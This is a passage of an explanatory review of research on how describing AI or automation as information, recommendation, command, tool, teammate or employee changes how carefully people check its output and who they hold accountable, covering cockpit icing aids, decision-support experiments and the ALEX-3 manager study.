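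Pilots have poor evidence for telling them apart. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice, though they often cannot see the tail. Most of the 6,407 pilots who received the survey did not reply. An autopilot can also hide the effect of ice by compensating for it. The research programme that ran the survey was developing a system to infer icing from changes in how the aircraft flies.

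The cockpit could present that system's output in any of these forms:

| Presentation | Stage and level | What the pilot still has to settle | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ice on the tail" | Analysis; level 1 for the decision | Is that true, and what should I do about it? | The aircraft carries on as before |
| "Recommended: this recovery" | Decision, level 4 | Is this the right recovery for what is wrong? | The aircraft carries on as before |
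| "Recovery begins unless you veto" | Decision and action, level 6 | Do I have a reason to stop this, and time to do so? | The recovery begins |

A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can check the claim against the airspeed, the power setting and the trim. The check is worthwhile because Bragg's group found in simulations that the downdraught from certain long atmospheric waves can reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does. A pilot who reads only the recommended recovery must first infer the diagnosis before making the same check. If the system will act unless the pilot vetoes it, the pilot has to do all this before the time runs out, and a pilot who is busy with something else has in effect agreed.

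The first two messages carry almost the same information, because a trained pilot knows which recovery goes with which kind of ice. They differ in whether the pilot or the system works out the recovery. Bragg and colleagues describe a *status display* as presenting the icing situation and leaving the response to the crew. A *command display* recommends the action, so the crew doesn't have to work it out from the diagnosis. Working it out takes time a pilot may not have, but it also gives the pilot a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

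### What happens when the aid is wrong

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a status display and a command display in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. They divided 27 pilots equally into groups that flew with the status display, the command display or neither. Each pilot made 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

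Pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots with none when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. This drop in performance was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This supports informing pilots over commanding them, but informing still carries risk. A pilot who believes a false report of ice on the tail will reason soundly from it to the wrong recovery. The status display left pilots room to catch such errors, but they evidently caught only some of them. The study also had only nine pilots per group, and they met ice on one approach after another in a simulator, so they were expecting it, unlike most crews.

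McGuirl and Sarter (2006) later tried to help pilots judge the aid case by case. They had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continual updates on the aid's confidence. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The updates gave pilots new information about each case, so the improvement came from telling them more rather than from wording the same information differently.

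This pattern also appears outside aviation. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which 18 people matched enemy targets with friendly units under time pressure. One form of automated support set out the relevant information about the possible pairings. Three other forms gave decision support by ranking all the pairings, showing the best three or showing only the best one. The support was right in 80% of trials in one condition and 60% in the other.

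Reliable support made decisions faster. At 80% reliability, errors in the support reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of decision support than with information support. At 60%, errors did harm with both, so information support lost its advantage. The result at 80% fits Dell'Acqua's account of recruiters, in which people check less when a machine is usually right. It also suggests that "recommendation" is too coarse a category to be the only concern, since a ranked list of every option still influenced where people looked first and did the same kind of harm as a single answer.

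Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and ordered the systems by *degree of automation*, which rises when a system covers a later stage or works at a higher level within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better while the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed and were less aware of the situation. Their workload also tended to fall, though this trend was weaker. The problems were most likely to appear once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the cockpit example, that boundary lies between "ice on the tail" and "recommended: this recovery".

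The meta-analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it is better evidence of a pattern's direction than of its size. Researchers also dispute how far the pattern extends. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examined professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator. In an earlier reply to the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A control-room crew has colleagues, procedures and many independent instruments, any of which can expose a bad recommendation, while participants in a laboratory task often have only the screen.

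The laboratory result is probably the better guide for a single pilot with seconds to respond. It is less certain that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong list of road closures when a dispatcher has an hour and can phone drivers who know the roads.

### An AI that recommends, analyses or objects

AI decision support usually works at level 4, giving one answer, often with an explanation. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted that human advisers can also set out the pros and cons of each option or argue against the one the decision-maker prefers. They built all three kinds of help into a simple task and compared them.

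Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For each item, they gave an answer, saw the AI's contribution and answered again. On their own, people got about 80% right. Half of the groups had an AI that was right on 90% of the items and half had one that was right on 65%, and participants knew the figure. The help took one of three forms:

- The *recommender* named a category and highlighted the words that counted for and against it.
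- The *analyser* highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two likeliest, without choosing between them.
- The *devil's advocate* highlighted only words that counted against the participant's own answer and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI's prediction agreed with the participant.

When the AI was 90% accurate, people finished with significantly more correct answers if it recommended than if it analysed or played devil's advocate. When it was 65% accurate, people did best on average with the analyser, but only the difference from the devil's advocate was significant. Ma and colleagues conclude that an AI with low accuracy should analyse instead of recommending, which the accuracy results suggest but don't establish.

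The reliance results strengthen the case. With the 65% AI, over-reliance was significantly lower with the analyser and the devil's advocate than with the recommender. The devil's advocate also made people abandon correct answers. With the 90% AI, under-reliance was lowest with the recommender, which is unsurprising because the other two forms don't state the AI's prediction.

A short calculation shows why the best form of help depends on accuracy. Ma and colleagues define over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong predictions on which the person's final answer was also wrong, and under-reliance as the share of its correct predictions on which the final answer was wrong. If the AI's accuracy is a, over-reliance is O and under-reliance is U, then

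share of final answers that are wrong = (1 − a)·O + a·U

Suppose, with invented figures, that a recommender's users answer wrongly in 80% of cases where the AI is wrong (O) and 5% of cases where it is right (U), while for an analyser's users O is 60% and U is 12%. With an AI that is 90% accurate, the recommender's users get 12.5% of answers wrong and the analyser's users 16.8%. With one that is 65% accurate, the figures are 31.3% and 28.8%. The analyser becomes the better design because the AI is wrong more often, even though O and U stay the same. In general, for an AI with accuracy a, switching from recommending to analysing reduces errors only if O falls by more than a/(1 − a) times the rise in U. That ratio is 9 for the 90% AI and about 1.9 for the 65% AI.

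The 90% AI was wrong on two of the 20 news items, so each participant's over-reliance score in those groups is based on only two items. The formula also counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance, even when the person picked a third category that the AI had not predicted. The figures for the 65% AI deserve more confidence because they are based on seven wrong predictions.

People were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy, and with the 90% accurate AI they found it more demanding and more complex than the analyser. This reluctance matters outside an experiment, where operators can stop using the system. An objection raised every time, whether or not anything is wrong, also gives operators no information about the case.

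Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could recommend when it is confident and analyse when it is not. This is sensible, but operators would soon learn that an analysis without a recommendation means the AI is unsure. If a dispatcher's software usually proposes a schedule but today only lists the pros and cons of two, the dispatcher would take the change as a warning. Part of any benefit would come from that warning rather than from the analysis.

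### Evidence for and against hypotheses

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation, made a broader argument for withholding the recommendation in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that designers misjudged how people decide when they hoped people would use explanations to check whether a recommendation was sound. Someone who has just received an answer has little reason to study the case for it, and the explanation covers only the option the machine picked, although people need to compare options to choose between them.

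He proposes *evaluative AI*, which supports the person's reasoning about hypotheses. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would ask the system what in the record supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then ask the same about heart failure. The system supplies the evidence on both sides, and the doctor decides which hypotheses to pursue and when to stop.

One way to calculate such evidence is the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and an observation e, it is

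weight = log [ P(e, given h) / P(e, given not-h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the observations are independent given the hypothesis, their weights add.

Suppose the icing case has only two hypotheses, ice on the tail and ice on the wing, which are equally likely at first. Each piece of evidence has a weight, the base-2 logarithm of how many times as likely it is with ice on the tail as with ice on the wing. The numbers are invented. The control column is twitching, which is four times as likely with ice on the tail (+2). The trouble began when the flaps came down, which is twice as likely with ice on the tail (+1). The shaking is in the airframe, which is twice as likely with ice on the wing (−1). The total is +2, so the odds of ice on the tail are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

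A recommender would turn that total into "recommended: tail recovery", while an evaluative display would show the three separate weights. A pilot who thinks turbulence made the column twitch can then remove the +2, which leaves a total of zero and even odds. The recommendation alone doesn't allow this. The advantage depends on whether the operator has information the system lacks and time to use it. A pilot who removes evidence for a bad reason will reach a less accurate judgment than one who follows the recommendation.

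In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system based on weights of evidence. People who saw the evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI's errors, than people who received recommendations or explanations alone. However, they under-relied on the AI slightly more than people who received recommendations. The results are encouraging for the proposal, but the research group includes its originator.

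The analyser in Ma's experiment is close to what Miller has in mind, but it did worse than a recommender when the AI was right on 90% of items. The two results are compatible. By the formula above, withholding the answer helps when people can use the evidence well and the AI is wrong often enough for that to matter. When a machine clearly outperforms its operators, the extra thinking gives them more chances to abandon a correct answer.

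Another objection is that operators who choose which hypotheses to examine may examine only the ones they like. Showing them evidence against each hypothesis partly addresses this, but it doesn't help with hypotheses that never occur to them, which a recommendation sometimes includes.

### The assistant, the arbiter and the manager

Laboratory participants can ignore an AI without having to justify it to anyone. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months: six doctors, five people in banking and lending, and five whose systems schedule or otherwise direct work. The researchers asked who issued each system's decisions, who could contest them, who had to explain them and who bore the consequences, and they identified three roles.

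The doctors' systems were *assistants* that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies on a scan. The doctor made the decision and was responsible for the result. These doctors wanted help with checking. One radiologist wanted the software to report when a scan's quality or angle made it less reliable. He also said that experts and trainees saw the same explanation, although an expert needs a quick signal and a trainee needs the reasoning.

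The lenders' systems were *arbiters* that approved or refused loans, and employees had to tell the customers. "I didn't make the decision," one banker said, but "I still have to explain it." Another couldn't tell two friends in very similar situations why one was approved and the other refused. Checking a decision was of limited use to these employees because they could do little about what they found. Two of them knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical event or a natural disaster, but they had little opportunity to enter that context into the system.

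The remaining systems were *managers*, because their output became the expected course of action. Some assigned shifts and workstations. Others only made recommendations, and these are the most informative cases for studying the effect of description. A recruiting director explained that once the recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". This software is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, as is a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. But the medical profession expects doctors to evaluate the suggestion and overrule it where necessary, while the recruiter's colleagues expect an explanation for overruling it.

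Operators can be in very different positions even when their systems have the same formal function, and the vendor's term for that function doesn't show which position they are in. Lawyers face a similar difficulty when they ask whether a credit score that a bank always follows is still only a score.

The need to justify a disagreement should also reduce scrutiny, as an extension of Dell'Acqua's model suggests. Suppose that checking costs C, as before, and that overruling the machine costs a further K in explanations and awkwardness, with K below 1. If the recommendation is right with probability P, following it unchecked is worth P. Checking it is worth 1 − C − (1 − P)·K, because the operator has to overrule it whenever it proves wrong. Checking therefore pays only if

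(1 − P)(1 − K) > C

With C = 0.2 and K = 0, operators check recommendations they think are less than 80% likely to be right. With K = 0.5, they check only those below 60%. They check less because they have less to gain from finding a mistake, even though the output and everyone's estimate of its accuracy are unchanged. This is a prediction, and the interviews did not measure checking, but it is a plausible reason why an organisation's view of a system could matter more than the system's label.

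Workers did not always obey systems that had formal authority, either. A worker at a chain outlet described following the system's assignments for a while after an inspector's visit, then gradually returning to the crew's own arrangement. Lee and colleagues call the broader problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes although some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. They acknowledge that each role in their sample belongs mainly to one kind of workplace, so a difference between assistants and arbiters may really be a difference between medicine and lending. They also classified the roles themselves after the interviews, so the study does not show how workers would respond to hearing the words "assistant" or "manager".

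### Keeping the function fixed

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of the description, because the systems also differ in what they do. A command display includes a recovery that a status display leaves out, Ma's recommender shows a prediction that the analyser omits, and a lender's system actually refuses the loan. These studies are strong evidence that the division of work affects what operators do, and they can help a vendor who wants more scrutiny decide what to build. They cannot show what would happen if the vendor changed "recommends" to "informs" in the manual and left the product the same.

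To test that, an experimenter could give every pilot the same command display and the same freedom to ignore it, label the display "suggested recovery" for some pilots and "required recovery" for others, and count how many wrong commands each group followed. Few such experiments exist, but some studies have used similar designs.

Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared two ways of phrasing an AI's feedback. Their 204 participants judged whether the reasoning in short statements was logically valid. The AI explained to some participants why a statement did or did not hold up, and phrased the reasoning as a question for others. The questions helped people recognise flawed reasoning more than the explanations did. The two versions had much the same content, but the questions left the conclusion to the participants, so the AI's function changed slightly along with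 the wording.

In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) came closer to changing only how the AI's role was described. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training accounts of mental health crises and asked them to send either medical help or the police. Some received advice from a deliberately biased AI, which pointed towards the police more often when the man in crisis was African American or Muslim. The advice either recommended whom to call or flagged a feature of the situation, such as a risk of violence.

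Without AI, participants' decisions showed no bias against African American or Muslim men. With the biased recommendations, both clinicians and non-clinicians called the police more often for these men, but with the flags their decisions stayed unbiased. The participant made the final choice in every case, so the AI's formal role did not vary. The flag and the recommendation differ slightly in meaning, because "risk of violence" does not specify whether the risk is high enough to need the police. Still, this is better evidence than the cockpit studies provide that phrasing an output as information can protect a person's judgement from a bad system.

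This result is weaker evidence that the flags made people scrutinise the AI. Participants who ignored the flags would have produced the same result, and ignoring them was the right policy in this experiment because the AI was biased and people were unbiased without it. If the AI had correctly flagged a danger that the caller's account did not reveal, ignoring the flag would have led to worse decisions.

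## AI described as a tool, a teammate or an employee

A vendor's manual may describe a system as advisory, but the company that buys it can add its own description. AI agents are programs that can take actions as well as return text. Some companies now introduce them as members of staff, with a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers about this practice. In the survey, 31% said their leaders position AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company already lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The managers came from a commercial expert network, so the percentages may differ in firms generally.

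The researchers illustrate the practice with an invented finance department agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the amount and due date, looks for the matching purchase order and drafts a memo recommending whether to pay. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager has to approve the payment before any money goes out.

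A manager who uses a model through a chat window could think of it as a tool. Giving the same model a name, such as Heath Ledger, usually also changes the data it can reach and the steps it can take alone. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of these other changes, Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment that kept the work the same and changed the description of who had produced it.

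### Why an employee's work might get less checking

The proposed explanation is that managers see a tool's output as part of their own work, which they have to verify before signing, but see an employee's output as somebody else's work. Someone who finds a wrong total in a spreadsheet usually thinks "I made a mistake". Emma Wiles suggested in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that a person who started calling the spreadsheet Steve might eventually decide that Steve had made the mistake. In the same way, an employee seems the natural one to blame for errors in the work they produced.

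A careless human subordinate can bear part of the blame by losing a bonus or a job, but an AI has neither to lose. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that the firm would not penalise the AI for a mistake, but also that the mistake was "on the technology" and not on the human. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that people at another firm, which has an agent called Kevin, ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles and colleagues use the term *accountability wedge* for this gap, in which people feel that the system is responsible although only people and organisations can bear the consequences.

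They also borrow the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between *formal authority*, the right to approve something, and *real authority*, the effective control that comes from having the initiative and the information. The manager who signs Heath Ledger's memos has the same formal authority whatever the agent's title is. If the title makes the manager more willing to sign without reading, some of the real authority has passed to the agent.

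Wiles and colleagues expected this to happen mainly where a company had made the title "AI employee" credible, for example by listing AI agents on its organization chart. A manager whose company has never done so may take the title as a slogan.

### The experiment with ALEX-3

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budget documents. Managers in the same field received the same five documents, with the same planted errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to read that the drafts were produced by an AI tool, an AI employee called "ALEX-3" or a human employee called "Alex".

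The main measure of review quality was the *F1 score*, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, of which 8 are real errors. Precision is 8/12, or 67%, recall is 8/20, or 40%, and F1 is 0.50. F1 is low when a manager flags far too much or far too little. A manager who flagged 200 passages, including all 20 errors, would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18. A manager who flagged one real error and nothing else would score 0.10. Wiles and colleagues calculated F1 for each manager after pooling that manager's flags across all the documents.

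The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. They expected most managers to say yes if the request was free, so they asked a second version of the question with lottery-style tickets at stake. Almost all managers did say yes to the free version. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and others.

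The table shows the average under the tool label and how far the AI-employee label moved it.

| Outcome | All managers: tool | All managers: change | Firms listing AI agents: tool | Firms listing AI agents: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Precision | 70% | −3 points | 70% | −8 points |
| Requested further review, with tickets at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
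| Accountability assigned to self | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all managers, none of these changes was significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for F1 runs from a drop of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so the label is unlikely to have had an effect of 0.07 on managers in general. Some managers had not taken in the description, which may have made the comparison less clear. Only 76% of the tool group could later identify who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of the AI-employee group.

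Among managers whose companies list AI agents on an organizational chart, F1 scores fell by about 16% when the AI was described as an employee. These managers also assigned themselves less of the accountability, though still more than they assigned to the AI, and their requests for further review rose from 50% to about 72%.

F1 fell because recall and precision both fell, as managers missed more errors and flagged more passages that were fine. This pattern suggests less careful reading, although the researchers report no measure of how long participants spent. If the label had only made managers more reluctant to object, they would have kept the flags they were surest of, so precision would have risen while recall fell.

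### The human employee and the explanation

The results for "Alex", the human employee, do not fit the proposed explanation well. If managers check an AI employee's draft less because it feels like someone else's work, they should also check a human employee's draft less. They did not, since the average F1 score was practically the same for Alex as for the AI tool. Managers moved about 12 points of accountability to their team when Alex had written the drafts, but they kept nearly as much for themselves as they did with the tool. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a human subordinate.

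Another explanation is that these managers treated the label as information about the system. At a company with AI agents on its organisation chart, "AI employee" may bring to mind a system the company has vetted and assigned to a job, while "AI tool" may bring to mind a general chatbot. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. On this account, they checked less because they expected fewer errors, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model do.

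The AI-employee label did not make managers in either kind of firm more confident about signing off drafts, which counts against the idea that they expected better ones. Wiles suggests that managers did not necessarily think the work was good and felt that checking it was "already not my job". If so, managers checked less without reporting more trust, and a company that only surveyed their confidence would have missed the change.

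### How much the subgroup can support

The experiment randomly assigned the label each manager read, so it is fair to compare labels among managers at firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts. This comparison gives evidence that the label affected these managers. It gives weaker evidence that the organisation chart was the reason, because managers were not randomly assigned to firms.

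These managers differed from the others in several ways. They were more likely to work for companies with over 10,000 employees (31%, compared with 17%) and to hold the lowest of the three ranks in the survey (43%, compared with 30%). Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, firm size or working in the technology industry could explain the result, and none of these produced the same pattern. They report no such check for rank.

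Managers who reported AI agents on a chart were more likely to say that their company presents AI as a teammate, but also more likely to say that it presents AI as a tool, and twice as likely to say that it discourages using AI (18%, compared with 9%). Large companies can send mixed messages, which may explain these answers, but some of these managers may instead agree with survey statements more readily. If so, the group would include people whose firms have no AI on any chart.

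The group is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 members, or just over 60 for each label. The effect differed most clearly between the two kinds of firm in requests for further review (p ≈ 0.004), followed by the F1 score (p ≈ 0.03) and the accountability that managers assigned to themselves (p ≈ 0.06).

With results like these, it matters whether the researchers chose the comparison before they saw the data. Bedard registered the experiment reported in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) in January 2026, before the managers reviewed any documents. The public entry lists error detection, requests for further review, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as outcomes. It does not mention organisation charts or the division of accountability, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the researchers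 planned the subgroup analysis. However, the researchers asked about organisation charts in the first survey, which suggests they had the question in mind from the start.

Wiles and colleagues' comparison with the human employee adds less support than it appears to. They re-ran their analysis with "Alex" as the baseline instead of the AI tool and found the same effect specific to firms that list AI agents. But they left the statistical model otherwise unchanged, so the estimate had to be the same, and it matched to the last decimal place. The separate estimates for the human label are more informative. In the same firms, that label went with a slightly higher F1 score than the tool label (by 0.05) and with fewer requests for further review (by 14 points).

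### What else the descriptions changed

HCAMag reports that only one detail differed between the groups, but the texts that finance managers read differed in several:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the documents | You did, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time with the team | You "recently started using" it | Six months | Six months |
| Standing | None given | Direct report, on the organisation chart | Direct report, on the organisation chart |
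| Background | Generates text from earlier reports and guidelines | The same | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere |

The difference in tenure is the most serious problem. A manager has good reason to check a tool introduced last week more closely than a system that has been in the department for six months, regardless of what either is called. The tool text also had the manager produce the draft. That may be part of what "tool" means, but a company that renames an existing agent does not usually change who starts the work.

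Tenure alone does not easily explain the results, though. Everyone in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had been there for six months, but only managers at firms that list AI agents reviewed the documents less well. Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked Alex's work as carefully as the tool's. Tenure could still have mattered combined with experience, if managers who work with agents know how much an agent's output can improve in six months. Repeating the experiment with the same history for the tool and ALEX-3 would be an easy way to settle this.

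### Whether asking for help is passing the buck

Wiles described the extra requests for review to HCAMag as "kicking it down the road". The incentives suggest a kinder interpretation. Managers who asked for a further review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who did not ask kept the tickets they had. If p is a manager's probability of having caught fewer than half, asking is worth

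3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

tickets on average, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Managers at firms that list AI agents caught an average of 37% of the errors under the tool label, so asking was probably the right bet for most of them, yet only half of them took it.

Wiles and colleagues recorded whether each manager's request matched the manager's performance but do not discuss the result. At these firms, roughly 51% of managers made the right choice under the tool label and 68% under the AI-employee label. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a request is the right choice more often when managers catch fewer errors. Managers who were only avoiding work would also look much the same in these data as managers who knew they had not checked well.

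The effect on the finished documents depends on how many errors the second reviewer catches. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and a manager's decision to request a second review is unrelated to how many errors the manager caught. Under the tool label, the manager catches 37% of the errors and requests a second review half the time, so the two stages together catch about 49%. Under the AI-employee label, the manager catches 30% and requests a second review 72% of the time, and the total is again about 49%. The company would get documents of the same quality but pay for 44% more second reviews. If the second reviewer is also told that ALEX-3 wrote the draft, and also catches only 30%, the total under the AI-employee label drops to about 45%.

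Wiles recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. That would remove doubt about who is formally responsible, but the experiment does not show that it would restore careful checking. Managers in the AI-employee group already knew they supervised ALEX-3 and had to sign off on its work. Ownership might have more effect if the owner expected someone to check how well they had reviewed the documents.

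### How the finding changed in public accounts

The results above come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. HCAMag describes a July version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and gives the same 16% reduction for the same group of managers. Other summaries omit that the effect appeared only in that group. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice from BCG, the consultancy where Wiles's co-authors work, reports that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, participants found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. A reader would take that as the average effect, which was close to zero in the March draft.

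The two percentages may also measure different things. The draft's 16% is the fall in the F1 score, which depends on false alarms as well as missed errors. Recall fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%, which is closer to BCG's figure and to what "fewer errors" means.

In a summary for the BCG Henderson Institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that their randomised experiment found that humanising AI can "erode professional identity and trust". In the March draft, the evidence for this is correlational and comes from the survey. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee reported more worry about their jobs and less trust in how the company would use AI, but also more optimism and a stronger wish to adopt it. Companies that speak of AI employees may also be automating most aggressively, which would worry staff whatever the AI was called. In the experiment,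 describing AI as an employee did not change how many managers worried about their jobs.

Kropp was more careful in an interview with Fortune (2026). He said the researchers wanted companies to be aware of how putting AI on their organisation charts or naming it changes other people's behaviour, but were not telling them to avoid either practice.

### Seeing a teammate and being told about one

Employers who call AI a teammate usually hope staff will accept it and work with it more willingly. People who already think of their AI as a teammate tend to rate it highly. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked 751 employees who use AI at least weekly how far they considered it a tool, a support or a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate attributed more *agency* (the ability to plan and pursue goals) and more *conscious experience* (feelings and sensations)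 to it. These attributions were associated with higher ratings of usefulness and trust.

That survey measured how people perceived the AI's role, but a company controls only how it presents that role. An employee whose AI has been reliable for a year may come to think of it as a teammate because it has been useful, but introducing a new AI as a teammate would not give it that record.

Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson tested presentation in two experiments with American students, who read about a newcomer joining their team and never worked with one. In the experiment with the sharper contrast, 505 students read that the newcomer was an AI "tool" or an AI "teammate". Those who read "teammate" attributed more agency and conscious experience to the AI. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect on acceptance ran through perceived agency, and how much remained after accounting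 for the students' perceptions of the AI's mind:

| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Remaining direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Expected ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The label appears to have increased acceptance by making the AI seem more capable of acting for itself, and reduced it in some other way that the experiment did not identify. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson suggest that the label may have made students feel threatened. These effects partly cancel out, and for two of the three outcomes the simple association between label and acceptance was not significant.

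A summary such as "teammate raises acceptance through perceived agency" gives too little attention to the negative side. As in the study of the "caring" chatbot, the researchers controlled the label but not what people perceived. Students who liked the sound of the AI may have rated it higher on both agency and usefulness, which would make the positive path look stronger than it is. The overall effect matters most to an employer choosing a word, and this experiment gives no reason to expect "teammate" to make people more willing to use a system. Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* quotes Harris-Watson's concern that staff may resist the term or feel that the organisation is devaluing them.

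The "teammate" label had somewhat better results for trust. It raised trust in the AI's reliability by making the AI seem to have more agency, and raised a warmer, more personal kind of trust by making it seem more capable of conscious experience. Both estimates depend on the same assumption about what students perceived. The second effect is also a problem because an employer would be gaining trust by encouraging people to believe that a program has feelings.

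The other experiment, with 485 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "support" for both human and AI newcomers. Students rated the AI teammate's agency at 4.68 out of 7 and the AI support's at 4.35, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For human newcomers, the label made no significant difference to perceived agency. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson recommend middle terms such as "support" or "assistant", which might offer some of the benefit with less risk. The advice is plausible, but it relies on comparing separate groups of students who read different scenarios, because neither experiment compared "support" with "tool".

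### The case for calling AI a teammate

The best behavioural evidence for teammate language comes from teams of people. In work by Kane and colleagues (2005), cited by Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, people were more likely to accept a newcomer's ideas when the newcomer shared their group identity, even when the only sign of that identity was a group name or matching pens and name tags. If that carried over to AI, a team that ignores a good system might start to use its suggestions. But it may not carry over, since the same word affected impressions of human and AI newcomers differently.

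Some evidence also suggests that people get used to the idea of an AI employee. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, 58% of managers in the tool group said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the AI-employee label raised this by 11 points on average, a statistically significant effect. The estimate was about 9 points at firms that don't list AI agents and about 19 points at firms that do, but the study was too imprecise to show whether the two really differ. The label did not increase the share of managers who wanted to adopt AI tools for their work, but this share was already about 89% in the tool group, which left little room for an increase. The result might be different at companies whose staff are more reluctant.

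Other qualities of an AI system probably matter more for its acceptance than its label does. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, found that people are more receptive to an AI teammate they perceive as warm and competent. A company can make the system more competent, which helps the operator whatever the system is called.

A more practical argument is that treating an agent as an employee makes managers do things they should do anyway. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while people remain responsible for oversight and risk. He argues that this reduces confusion and improves adoption. But a company can write a job description for a tool, limit its access and review its error rate every month without calling it an employee. Fuller's advice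 is about how to manage the system, so the experiment with ALEX-3 gives no reason to reject it.

The word "tool" can also mislead. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) argues that it suggests a company can install an agent without reorganising any work, whereas agents act on their own initiative and need more layers of oversight than earlier software. "Teammate" blurs who is accountable because it implies a partner with something at stake. For example, a dispatcher needs to know that software rebooks deliveries overnight, which "tool" fails to convey, and that the software won't have to explain itself to an angry customer, which "teammate" obscures.

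Blurred responsibility could do more harm when an operator stands to gain from a bad decision. The managers reviewing ALEX-3's drafts had nothing to gain from leaving errors in. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they delegate by setting a goal, though this does not show that a job title would have the same effect. Still, a company that gives its agents names should expect some managers to excuse bad figures by saying that "Kevin" chose them.

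## Algorithm aversion and appreciation, and the response to errors

An operator who blames a system for a bad result may stop using it, even if it still forecasts better than the operator does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people do this even when it costs them money. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. Both results can hold because the first is mainly about what people do after watching a model make mistakes, and the second is about how they respond to the word "algorithm" when they know almost nothing else about the adviser.

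### Leaving a model after seeing it err

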